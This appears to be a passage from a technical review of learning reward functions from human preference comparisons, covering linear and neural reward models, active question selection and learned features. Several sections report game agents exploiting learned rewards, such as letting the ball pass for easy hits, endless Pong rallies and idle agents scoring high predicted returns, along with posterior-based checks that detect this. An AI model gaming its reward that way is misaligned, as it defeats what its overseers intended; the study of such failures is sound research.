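A score can be low even when the network has learned the reward well, because the agent may have failed to maximise that reward or the person may have wanted something other than points. Ibarz and colleagues used the same convolutional design for the reward but trained the agent with an algorithm based on DQN. With 6,800 synthetic comparisons, the score rose from zero to 1,600 in Enduro and from 20 to 100 in Breakout, but fell from 10,000 to 3,000 in Beam Rider. Such large changes in both directions suggest that the reinforcement learning algorithm mattered at least as much as the reward model.

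Plots of the learned reward against the true one showed that the two generally agreed well when the reward was learned from synthetic answers, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. But a comparison shows only which clip is better, not by how much, and this remained a problem. In Seaquest, the agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The reward model did not capture how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies, and the penalty for running out of air was too small to outweigh the extra time for shooting.

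People's answers sometimes taught the agent a goal other than the game's score. In this later study, the human judge for Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could then gain reward by letting the ball go past, because the restart offered an easy hit.

The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips had not shown the situations the agent later reached. Fixed features would not have prevented this, as the winding road example showed.

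### Keeping level in Enduro

Christiano and colleagues also taught an agent to drive alongside the other cars in Enduro instead of overtaking them. The game's score does not reward this, so they made about 1,300 comparisons themselves. The instructions were to avoid passing or being passed, though an empty road was acceptable. After 4 million frames, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for a substantial part of each run.

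The goal depends on how the player's car moves relative to the others, not on where any one car appears on the screen. A designer with access to the speeds inside the game could express most of this goal with one negatively weighted feature, the absolute difference between the player's speed and the nearest car's. The network had to learn something equivalent from pixels. The result was less reliable than a direct measurement would have been, and the agent had trouble when the background changed.

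## What replaced hand-coded features, and at what cost?

Christiano and colleagues dropped the early assumptions that the reward is linear in its inputs and that its features are listed beforehand. They kept only the assumption that rewards add up over time. Later, some researchers kept hand-made features but replaced the weighted sum with a more flexible function, while others kept the weighted sum and learned some or all of the features.

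### A flexible function of hand-made features

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and these were the reward model's two features. A weighted sum of speed and angle is highest at an extreme, such as the hardest shot as far to the left as possible, so no choice of weights can favour a target in the middle. Distances to the targets would have been better features, but the robot did not have the targets' locations.

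Bıyık and colleagues therefore wrote the reward of a trajectory as f(Ψ), where Ψ holds its features and f is an unknown function. They modelled f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. How strongly the rewards of two shots vary together depends on the distance d between their features, as exp(−θd²). With θ = 1, this is 0.78 for shots 0.5 apart and 0.02 for shots 2 apart, so an answer about one shot mostly affects the estimates for similar shots. (A correction to the formula fixes the undetermined constant by setting the reward of one arbitrary trajectory to zero.)

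The estimated reward is still a weighted sum of bumps, like the one in the 2014 cart-pole task. But the bumps are centered on the trajectories the person has compared, so their number grows with the number of answers. The method also drops additivity, because f scores a whole trajectory at once.

Ten people gave each of eight targets a different score and then compared pairs of shots, 15 pairs for each method. The Gaussian process correctly predicted 74 percent of their answers to new questions, and the linear model 62 percent. On average, people rated the Gaussian process's best shot 6.9 out of 9 and the linear model's 3.4. When the training questions were chosen at random, the Gaussian process's accuracy was 62 percent and its best shot was rated 5.1, so the choice of questions mattered too. The accuracy figures are coarse because each person answered only five test questions.

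In simulations where the person's true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process eventually matched it. The Gaussian process also requires heavy computation when there are many features, and someone still has to choose them. For example, if its only inputs are a shot's speed and angle, the reward it learns cannot depend on anything else about the shot.

### One learned feature beside four hand-coded ones

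In earlier driving studies, researchers fitted linear rewards to different people's comparisons and found that the resulting cars all drove almost the same way. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, suspected that the features could not express how the people differed. They kept four hand-coded features, for lane position, speed, heading and distance from another car, and added a fifth computed by a small neural network. The reward was still a weighted sum of the features.

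Fifteen licensed drivers each compared 100 pairs of simulated drives, then another 75 pairs as a test. With the learned feature, the reward model's accuracy on the test improved for 14 of them, by 2 to 21 percent. For the remaining driver, accuracy with the hand-coded features alone was already the highest in the group. The best trajectories also began to differ from person to person.

Katz and colleagues trained the network's 601 parameters on only 70 answers per person. The result depended on the random starting values, so they trained the network 40 times for each person and used that person's other 30 answers to pick the five best versions. Fitting only the weights of fixed features would not have required repeated training.

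For one driver, the new feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight along the road. The hand-coded heading feature was a sine curve, which is still at 94 percent of its maximum when the car points 20 degrees off course. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting the shape of an existing feature.

The learned feature also favoured keeping away from the other car, but it did not distinguish being ahead of it from being behind it, because the network's inputs included the distance between the cars but not which was in front. When Katz and colleagues added an input that combined the gap along the road with the difference in speed, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be ahead. A person no longer had to write the feature's formula, but still had to supply the measurements it needed.

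### Learning the whole reward while the agent trains

Akrour and colleagues could find a new policy between one question and the next because their tasks were small. An Atari agent took about a day to train. Starting again after each of 5,500 answers would have taken 15 years, so Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
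2. A second process picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. A third process fits the reward predictor to the answers so far and passes the updated predictor to the agent.

The processes run at the same time, so the reward changes while the agent is learning to maximise it. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy in small steps and had worked with changing rewards before. For the robots, they also adjusted a bonus for varied actions, because an agent that has settled into one behaviour may explore too little when the reward changes. They normalised the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because the rewards' average level and scale are arbitrary.

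The predictor used the Bradley–Terry model with one change. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 · 1/(1 + exp(−z)) + 0.05,

where z is A's lead in total predicted reward. If z is 10, the unmodified model gives B a probability of about 0.00005, and a single careless answer for B would distort the fit badly. With the change, B's probability is 0.05.

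The predictor was an ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network trained on a different random sample of the answers, and the agent received the average of their rescaled outputs. To choose questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions differed most. Suppose the three networks predict a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance that the person will prefer the left clip. The person's answer should then help decide between them. If all three predict 50 percent, the clips may be equally good.

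The ensemble took the place of the posterior distribution in the earlier linear systems. Checking thousands of candidate weight vectors against the answers takes little compute when the reward is linear. A network would have to process all the clips again for each candidate, and random parameter values would almost never fit the answers.

The questions also had to continue throughout training. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons came at the start, from a randomly initialised policy. The rate of questions then fell gradually, reaching half its initial value after 2 million steps. For the Atari games, the predictor trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that older behaviour did not outweigh the agent's current behaviour.

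### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested these choices by removing them one at a time, using synthetic answers. Asking all the questions at the start worked particularly badly and produced the endless Pong rallies. The predictor had learned only part of the true reward. An early agent misses most balls, so its clips probably contain much more evidence about losing points than about winning them. The answers were synthetic and the network could see the whole screen, so neither human error nor a missing input explains the failure.

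Choosing clips by disagreement was less clearly useful, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and said they would ideally have chosen questions by the expected value of the answer, as APRIL does. In the Atari games, they also tested learning from comparisons against learning from the clips' actual scores. Results differed considerably between games, and neither method was consistently better.

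Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips their answering time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in this proportional range.

### The cost of a learned reward

Christiano and colleagues estimated that they used about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time. Their contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and the experiments with people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. In five minutes, a contractor could answer 60 to 100 questions, while an expert in the 2014 bicycle task would have watched about one successful run. The estimate is rough because nobody measured how long a person would have taken to judge the early runs.

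Labour for 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. That holds for contractors judging game clips, but an expert's time or time on a real robot may cost far more.

Switching to a network also lost some advantages of the linear model that these figures do not show. Fitting a network is not a convex problem, so training from different starting values can produce different rewards. Three networks also give a much poorer estimate of the remaining uncertainty than thousands of samples from a posterior, which can show how likely a proposed policy is to be bad.

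The learned reward also became hard to interpret. It has thousands of parameters that mean little individually, so a person has to infer what it rewards from the agent's behaviour or from plots of its output. Katz and colleagues kept their four hand-coded features partly for this reason.

### A weighted sum of learned features

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) returned to the weighted sum to recover a posterior in Atari games. Its method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, first trains a network to turn four consecutive screen images into 64 numbers. It then freezes the network and uses those numbers as the features φ(s) in r(s) = w · φ(s).

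Training for each game started with 12 recordings of mediocre play by partly trained agents, ranked by score. The network learned its features from several tasks at once. Simple predictors used the features to predict which of two clips came from the higher-ranked recording, which action the agent had taken between two images, what the next features would be, and how far apart in time two images were. Another part of the network reconstructed the images. Only the clip comparison used the rankings.

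After freezing the features, Brown and colleagues summed them once over each recording, so a recording's total reward is w · Φ, where Φ is its vector of feature totals. To sample from the posterior, the algorithm starts with a random w of length 1, changes it slightly, rescales it, and checks how well the new vector fits the 66 pairs in the ranking. It always accepts a vector that fits better and sometimes accepts one that fits worse.

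Checking a candidate reward takes 12 dot products of 64 numbers, or 768 multiplications. If every parameter of the network could change, each check would have to run all the images in the 12 recordings through the network again. An ordinary laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes without a graphics processor. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours for one sample, because it has to train an agent for each candidate reward. Much of that difference comes from using comparisons instead of demonstrations, since checking a reward against a comparison doesn't require training an agent.

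Brown and colleagues then trained agents on the average reward in the posterior. The table compares these agents with agents trained by T-REX, an earlier method that learned a single reward network from the same recordings. The last column shows the higher of two results for each game from a test in which the features were trained without the rankings.

| Game | Best recording | Weighted sum of learned features | T-REX | Weighted sum, features trained without rankings |
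|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 180 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 221 | 367 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 587 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 747 | 683 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 396 |

The weighted sum beat the best recording in all five games and beat T-REX in three. The linear form therefore did no obvious harm, but the scores don't show that it helped, because the lead over T-REX may come from the extra training tasks or from differences in how the two methods scaled the reward.

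The last column gives better evidence of what caused the earlier failures. The form of the reward and the recordings were the same, and only the way the features were trained differed. Without the rankings, the agent scored below the best recording in three games and earned nothing in Enduro. A weighted sum was enough for good play when its features suited the game, which suggests that the main obstacle was the choice of features, not linearity.

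However, assuming that reward is linear in learned features is much weaker than assuming it is linear in a fixed list. The reward predictor that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari also ended in a weighted sum of 64 learned numbers. They trained the features and weights together, whereas Brown and colleagues froze the features before fitting the weights. With frozen features, fitting w to the comparisons is again a convex problem, and sampling from the posterior takes little compute.

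The 66 comparisons are not equivalent to 66 of the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues collected, because each covered whole recordings, the ranking came from the true score and so had no errors, and for most games the features were trained on 60,000 pairs of shorter clips cut from the same recordings. The ranking contains only about 29 bits of information, far too little to determine 64 weights, so many weight vectors fit it. The posterior shows how much their predictions differ.

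Sampling many rewards helped detect agents that exploited the learned reward. In Beam Rider, an agent that never acts scores no points but survives until the game times out. Its average predicted return was 102.5, almost twice that of the best of four partly trained agents. But under the least favourable 5 percent of the sampled rewards, its predicted return was −1,557 or lower, while the corresponding figure for the best trained agent was 31.5. The wide spread indicated that the recordings contained little information about such behaviour.

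The warning was not reliable. In Seaquest, the idle agent was predicted to do best even at the 5 percent level, until Brown and colleagues added one recording of idling to the bottom of the ranking. In Breakout, the posterior gave a poor lower bound to an agent that scored 401, because no recording had shown such good play. Adding that agent and an idle one to the ranking corrected the predictions for both.

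The length of a game also affected its predicted return. In Space Invaders, a person who hid behind a barrier without shooting scored nothing but had a higher predicted return than one who shot only some of the aliens, because hiding made the game last longer. The order reversed when the researchers compared only the first 600 steps. A small positive reward at every step can produce this error, just as adding a constant did in Knox and colleagues' grid world.

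The posterior also covers only the weights w, with the learned features assumed to be correct. If the network has discarded something that matters, it will be missing from every posterior sample. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* leaves detecting such missing features to future work. The weights are also not readable, although some of the Enduro features visibly rose when the agent passed other cars.

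Reward models for language models also apply a linear layer to learned features. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes putting a probability distribution over that layer's weights as a common way to estimate uncertainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does something similar with an output layer of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model.

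### How many answers later methods need

Better features have also reduced the number of comparisons that control tasks require. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, trained features to predict the next state and put a linear layer on top to compute the reward. The features could learn from all of the agent's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody had judged. Unlike Brown and colleagues' features, these kept changing throughout training.

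On three simulated walking and running tasks with 50 synthetic answers, the better of the two versions for each task earned 65 to 70 percent as much reward as an agent trained on the true reward. *PEBBLE* earned 21 to 38 percent with 50 answers and 56 to 86 percent with 500. Metcalf and colleagues said their method matched existing methods with a tenth of the answers, which is accurate for the four-legged robot but slightly overstates the results for the other two. Manipulation tasks still needed many more answers. With 10,000, one version reached 65 percent on pressing a button and 47 percent on sweeping an object into a hole, and the other failed on both.

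*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) also made a posterior over a whole reward network practical. It used a network with two layers of 64 units but let the parameters vary in only 200 directions, which were found from a short initial round of training. The parameters are θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the starting point, A is a fixed matrix and z holds 200 adjustable numbers. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates a Gaussian distribution over z by treating the predicted preference as approximately linear in z near the current estimate.

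On 12 control tasks with 60 synthetic comparisons each, this method predicted preferences at least as well overall as four alternatives. It ran about five times faster than an ensemble and over 40 times faster than sampling only the last layer's weights. Agents trained with any of the methods performed about equally well, so the better predictions did not clearly improve behaviour. When the comparisons came from a crowd of people with differing preferences, none of the methods predicted them well.

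The number of comparisons needed still depends heavily on the task. *PB²* (2025) uses 4 to 20 comparisons for moving a point around a plane or a maze, about as many as the early linear systems needed for their small tasks. For robot manipulation, *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of clips with clearly different movements, which are easier to judge, and directs the agent's exploration towards behaviour people prefer.

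Other methods get most of their preference judgments from pretrained models. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a few human comparisons and the features of a pretrained video model to infer preferences for other pairs, so any bias in the video model can enter the reward. *MAPL* (2026) trains walking robots on the judgments of several pretrained models, each scoring one aspect of the movement, such as stability, smoothness or how closely the robot follows a target speed. As with hand-coded features, someone still has to choose which aspects matter, although the models that score them are learned.

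## Where are linear reward models still used, and why?

Researchers still use weighted sums of features as reward models. In 2017, the same year Christiano and colleagues replaced weighted sums of hand-coded features with a neural network, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh et al.) used one to learn how people want a car to drive. In 2026 researchers are still publishing methods that fit weights to a short list of features, though language models now write some of the lists.

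### Composing questions about driving

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), a doctoral thesis that covers this work in detail, lists five features: how close the car is to the edge of the road, how well it keeps to its lane, how far its speed is from the limit, how well it points along the road, and how close it is to another car. The score for a drive is the weighted sum of these features over a horizon of five time steps. The model therefore makes all three of the early assumptions.

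Each question shows two drives that start from the same position, with the other car moving the same way in both. The algorithm generates the whole situation, including the starting positions, the other car's motion and how the person's car responds in each drive, so the questions can cover situations that rarely occur in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

To choose a question, the algorithm keeps a sample of weight vectors that are plausible given the answers so far. Suppose it has 1,000 of them and the person answers without error. If 900 score drive A above drive B, the answer "A" rules out only 100. If they split evenly, either answer rules out 500. The algorithm looks for the question that rules out the most vectors in the worse case.

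Because people make mistakes, an answer really only lowers the probability of the weight vectors that it contradicts. Let d be the feature totals of drive A minus those of drive B, and let f be the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The algorithm maximises

min( E[1 − f(w · d)], E[1 − f(−w · d)] ),

where the averages run over the sampled weight vectors. The two terms are the amounts of probability, or volume, that the answers "A" and "B" would remove, so the method is known as volume removal. The expression changes smoothly with d, and d changes smoothly with the cars' movements, so the algorithm can improve a question by making small adjustments to the drives.

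In tests with a simulated driver, the algorithm estimated the weights more accurately than two alternatives, one that composed questions without trying to make them informative and one that chose from a fixed sample of questions. But when the algorithm could pick any feature difference d directly, without having to find two drives that produce it, the fixed sample did just as well. A sample can cover a space of five feature differences much more easily than the space of all starting positions and control sequences.

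Sadigh and colleagues then adjusted the weights to individual people, starting from a reference distribution and using ten answers from each person. People preferred drives produced by their learned weights to drives produced by altered weights. However, most people ended up with very similar weights, which Sadigh attributed to the limitations of the features and the simulator. Katz and colleagues later tackled this problem with a learned feature. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) instead uses seven hand-coded driving features, including one for staying in the right lane, and asks people about the features as well as the drives.

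### A useless question with a perfect score

Volume removal can give its highest score to a question whose answer gives no information about the weights. If the two drives are identical, d is zero and both answers have a probability of one half under every weight vector. Either answer then removes half the volume, the most any question can guarantee. But it removes the same share from every weight vector, so their relative plausibility doesn't change.

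*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) compares volume removal with information gain, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about w. Suppose two weight vectors are equally likely, and one gives drive A a 90 percent chance of being preferred while the other gives it 10 percent. Under volume removal, this question scores one half, the same as a question comparing two identical drives. Its information gain is about 0.53 bits, whereas the identical pair's is zero.

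In simulation, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in every task tested. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes, especially early on, because the questions were easier. Adding an "about equal" option stopped identical pairs from being the best question under volume removal, but learning was still faster with information gain.

### Ten questions at a time

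The person has to wait while the system composes a question. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured an average wait of 79 seconds per driving question. At that rate, 150 questions would mean more than three hours of waiting. They reduced the wait by choosing ten questions at once.

Their algorithm starts with 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and computes each pair's feature difference once. For each batch, it scores all the pairs and keeps the best 200. The ten highest-scoring pairs would often be nearly identical, so the algorithm finds the two pairs with the closest feature differences, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten remain. The table gives the average time to generate one question.

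| Task | Features | One at a time | In batches of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 4 | 79.2 s | 5.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 6 | 177.4 s | 4.1 s |
| Mountain car | 3 | 96.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Swimming robot | 3 | 188.9 s | 4.1 s |
| Tossing an object | 4 | 149.3 s | 3.9 s |

Some of this saving comes from the batch method picking questions from a list made beforehand, while the one-at-a-time method creates each question from scratch. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledged this but pointed out that a one-at-a-time method using the list would still have to update its weight samples and search again after every answer.

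The disadvantage of batches is that later questions can't be based on the answers to earlier ones in the same batch. On an artificial problem where the algorithm could set the features directly, choosing questions one at a time required fewer answers. But this method did poorly on the landing and tossing tasks, probably because the search for a question got stuck at a poor solution.

Random trajectories are enough for the list because the same weights apply to good and bad behaviour. If a person prefers a clumsy landing with a slow final descent to an equally clumsy one with a fast descent, the algorithm also learns something about good landings. A linear model can therefore learn from comparisons of failures alone, as long as the failures vary in every feature.

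Many of these features describe a whole trajectory, such as the greatest height of the tossed object or its final distance from the closest basket. They are not sums over time steps, so the reward is still linear in known features but is no longer a sum of per-step rewards.

Ten people answered 150 questions each on driving and on tossing. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving in the test scenario, where the speed was fixed and the system chose only the steering. About 100 were enough for tossing, where people could choose either of two baskets as the target. A successful throw into either basket has zero distance from the closest basket, so that feature alone can't capture which one a person prefers, but horizontal range can because one basket is farther away. If both baskets had been at the same range, the four features might not have been enough to capture the preference.

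Eight of the ten people had similar driving weights, but the other two differed on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second treated some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. A designer can see these preferences in the weights and decide not to use those weights in a car.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, replaced volume removal with information gain and found a better way to balance informativeness against variety. Their method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In a simple version, a pair of questions with information scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity S gets a value of

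(q₁q₂)² (1 − S²).

Two questions that each score 1 but have a similarity of 0.9 have a combined value of 0.19. Two that each score only 0.8 but have a similarity of 0.1 have a combined value of about 0.41, so the second pair ranks higher. The algorithm builds the batch by repeatedly adding the question that most increases the value of the whole set.

In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, this method learned faster than the other batch methods on four of five tasks. On the landing task, the 2018 method was still the best. The time per driving question fell from 36 seconds to about 3. Composing questions one at a time took too long to test on a robot arm with a large action space.

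### Language models write the features

In all these experiments the researchers wrote the features themselves. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) used language models to write them. One model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. The two models discuss what people might want and which of those things the available measurements can capture, then write each feature as a short Python function. For setting pandemic restrictions, the features might include the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the current rules. The models also guess the range of each feature's total over a run.

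A person then compares imagined trajectories, each a list of feature totals drawn at random from those ranges. One question might be whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. Generating these questions doesn't require running a policy, because a linear model uses only the totals. Some imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, but answers about them can still narrow the range of possible weights.

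If the answers contain no mistakes, the system chooses questions using the version space, the set of weight vectors consistent with the answers so far. For each pair of imagined trajectories, it computes the range of the first trajectory's reward minus the second's across these weight vectors. If the range is −2 to 3, the weight vectors disagree about which trajectory is better, and the question scores 5. If the range is 1 to 10,000, they all prefer the first trajectory, and the question scores zero. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare.

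Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the system on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. No people took part, and in one experiment a language model answered the comparisons after reading a description of the goal. They measured success with the rank correlation between the learned and true rewards on 500 test trajectories, which is 1 if both rewards put the trajectories in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

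On insulin dosing, with a description that a careful person could write, the system's correlation was 0.85 for a reward that prioritised health risks and 0.89 for one that prioritised cost and the risk of death. When a language model wrote the whole reward function directly from the same descriptions, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.79. These are averages over only three runs, and the runs behind the 0.27 varied widely. The system usually did better than direct prompting on the other tasks too, but for one highway reward, which traded speed against safe distances, its correlation was close to zero and direct prompting reached 0.27.

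In another experiment, a program based on the true reward answered the comparison questions. The system needed far fewer comparisons than a neural network trained on real trajectories. But the true reward could not score imagined trajectories, so the researchers first fitted a substitute to the ranking of the 500 test trajectories. The simulated answers therefore contained information about the test, which may have made the linear model look better than it would have with a person answering.

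The features mattered at least as much as the questions. The results were much worse when the researchers drew imagined values for the raw measurements (312 in the pandemic task) instead of the designed features.

The researchers did not train policies on the learned rewards because training required too many resources on these tasks. The test trajectories came from agents learning to maximise the true reward, so the trajectories may not include the behaviour an agent would find by maximising the learned one.

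### A person derives the features from their goals

Shi and Knox have the designer choose the features but provide a procedure for finding them. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters. For a car journey, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes both matter because they reduce cost, so the designer replaces them with a single feature, the cost of the trip in dollars.

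The next step removes redundant features using a diagram of causes and effects. A feature counts as covered if it is on the list or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose that speed and road roughness fully determine a passenger's discomfort. Measuring speed and roughness takes 1 unit of effort each, while measuring discomfort takes 5 because it requires a survey. The cover that takes the least effort is then speed and roughness. Shi and Knox proved that a standard network-flow algorithm finds the least-effort cover efficiently for a diagram of any size.

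But even when the feature list covers everything that matters, a weighted sum may not be able to express the reward. Discomfort, for example, might depend on speed multiplied by roughness, since a fast drive on a smooth road is comfortable. A reward linear in discomfort would then not be linear in speed and roughness, so the designer would have to add their product to the list.

The algorithm fits the weights by finding a central point in the region of weight vectors consistent with every answer. It then constructs two hypothetical trajectories whose comparison cuts the region through that point. In the earlier driving example, with two features and a 63-degree range of directions left, six comparisons that each halved the range exactly would leave about one degree.

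Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers never contradict each other. However, this is true whatever the person answers, because every question cuts through the middle of the region and leaves some weight vectors on either side. The region therefore never becomes empty, even if an answer was careless or a feature is missing. Repeating a few earlier questions would at least expose careless answers. Shi and Knox give proofs but no experiments, so it is not yet known how well people can follow the procedure or how often the resulting list is complete.

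### Editing the features in words

The feature list may also need to change after the robot is in use. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person corrects a robot in ordinary language and a language model edits the features. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model adds a feature for distance from the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronic devices, and then removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. The robot learns the weights from demonstrations, not comparisons, but the reward is still a weighted sum of features.

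The researchers compared this method with three others on a 9-by-9 grid, in seven scenarios that required different edits. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. The full method scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in every scenario. In the scenario that required all three kinds of edit, it scored 0.99. A method that could only add features scored 0.69, one that could only remove them from a long initial list scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the whole list in one step scored 0.78.

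The broadening step matters when the robot's surroundings change. In a simulated task with a seven-joint arm, the objects on the table changed between corrections. A robot that had learned only to avoid the laptop would have needed another correction for a phone. The full method learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

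Twelve people then typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated the full method significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended effects. They rated it significantly higher than the remove-only method only on understanding their intent. The researchers told participants what the robot should take into account, so the study did not test whether people can work out their own preferences.

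The language model interprets corrections using common sense, which works for coffee and laptops but may fail for an unusual personal preference. The method also does not use corrections to infer the weights. If a person says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature but can learn to give it more weight only from demonstrations.

### What the guarantees leave out

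Linear rewards are also convenient for theory, because with a fixed list of features, learning the reward only requires finding a few numbers. Sadigh proved a bound for volume removal, assuming that the person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in the given features, and ignoring errors from sampling and from the search for questions. The algorithm removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, with ε = 0.05, if the best strategy removes some volume with 20 questions, the algorithm removes at least 95 percent as much with 60.

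The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes, on average, no more volume if the algorithm asks it later. Bıyık and Sadigh extended the result to batches, but their bound is larger by a factor of the batch size, so with batches of ten, the 60 questions become 600. Their proof assumes that only one question in each batch removes any volume, which makes the bound far more pessimistic than their experimental results.

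Removing volume is not the same as learning the weights. An algorithm that always showed two identical drives would satisfy the theorem, because it would remove half the remaining volume each time, yet it would learn nothing. (In practice, Sadigh used a simplified formula in place of the logistic function. Under that formula an identical pair removes no volume, so the problem may not have arisen in the driving experiments.)

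The theorem also takes the features as given. If one is missing, the true reward may not correspond to any weight vector, and the algorithm can remove volume at the guaranteed rate while converging on a wrong answer. The bound that Shi and Knox use has the same limitation, since it covers the number of questions needed to find n weights but not the effort needed to find the right n features. A guarantee for unknown features would have to allow for rewards that no weighted sum of the current features can express.

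Elsewhere in the thesis, Sadigh took a step in that direction by asking how a self-driving car should allow for errors in its model of a human driver. The driver's true reward might not be linear, or the designers might have missed a feature. Suppose the learned reward R differs from the true reward R_true by less than δ for every possible action. Let u* be the best action under R, and let u be the action that the driver actually takes, which is the best under R_true. Then

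R(u) > R_true(u) − δ ≥ R_true(u*) − δ > R(u*) − 2δ.

The learned reward of the driver's action must therefore be within 2δ of the highest. Suppose the learned rewards are 10 for staying in lane, 9.2 for drifting towards the car and 7 for cutting in front of it. If δ is 0.5, the driver might drift but will not cut in, so the designers need to check that the car can cope with drifting.

This argument works whether or not the true reward is linear, but it requires knowing δ. Sadigh proposed estimating the distribution of errors by asking people to compare drives and checking how often, and by how much, their answers disagree with the learned reward. The quality of the estimate depends on which drives are compared. If a driver cares about cyclists and none of the comparisons includes one, the estimated error will be too small.

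### When a weighted sum is a sound choice

Linear rewards suit tasks where people can name the few things that matter and a program can measure them. Insulin dosing may be one, because doctors can list the health risks and costs, and a designer can compute them from patient records. An elegant backflip is a worse candidate, because people can recognise one more easily than they can say what makes it elegant.

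The case for linear reward models is stronger when answers are scarce. Seventy answers were enough to fit four driving weights, whereas the networks for Atari games needed thousands. But a short list of features doesn't always keep the number of answers small. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 1,000 error-free answers or 2,000 noisy ones in their main tests with the true reward. That many answers is practical to get from a program but a lot to ask of a doctor.

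A weighted sum is also useful when someone has to approve the reward before it is used. In a driving task, a reviewer can see that collisions have too little weight and object before the car drives. To compare weights, the reviewer must know the features' units. The same preference gives distance a weight of 1 per kilometre or 0.001 per metre, so a small weight does not necessarily mean the feature matters little.

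Before relying on the weights, a designer can test the feature list by showing people pairs of behaviours with equal feature totals, which a linear model must score equally. If people consistently prefer one behaviour in a pair, the list is missing something they care about, and the designer can use that pair to work out what it is.
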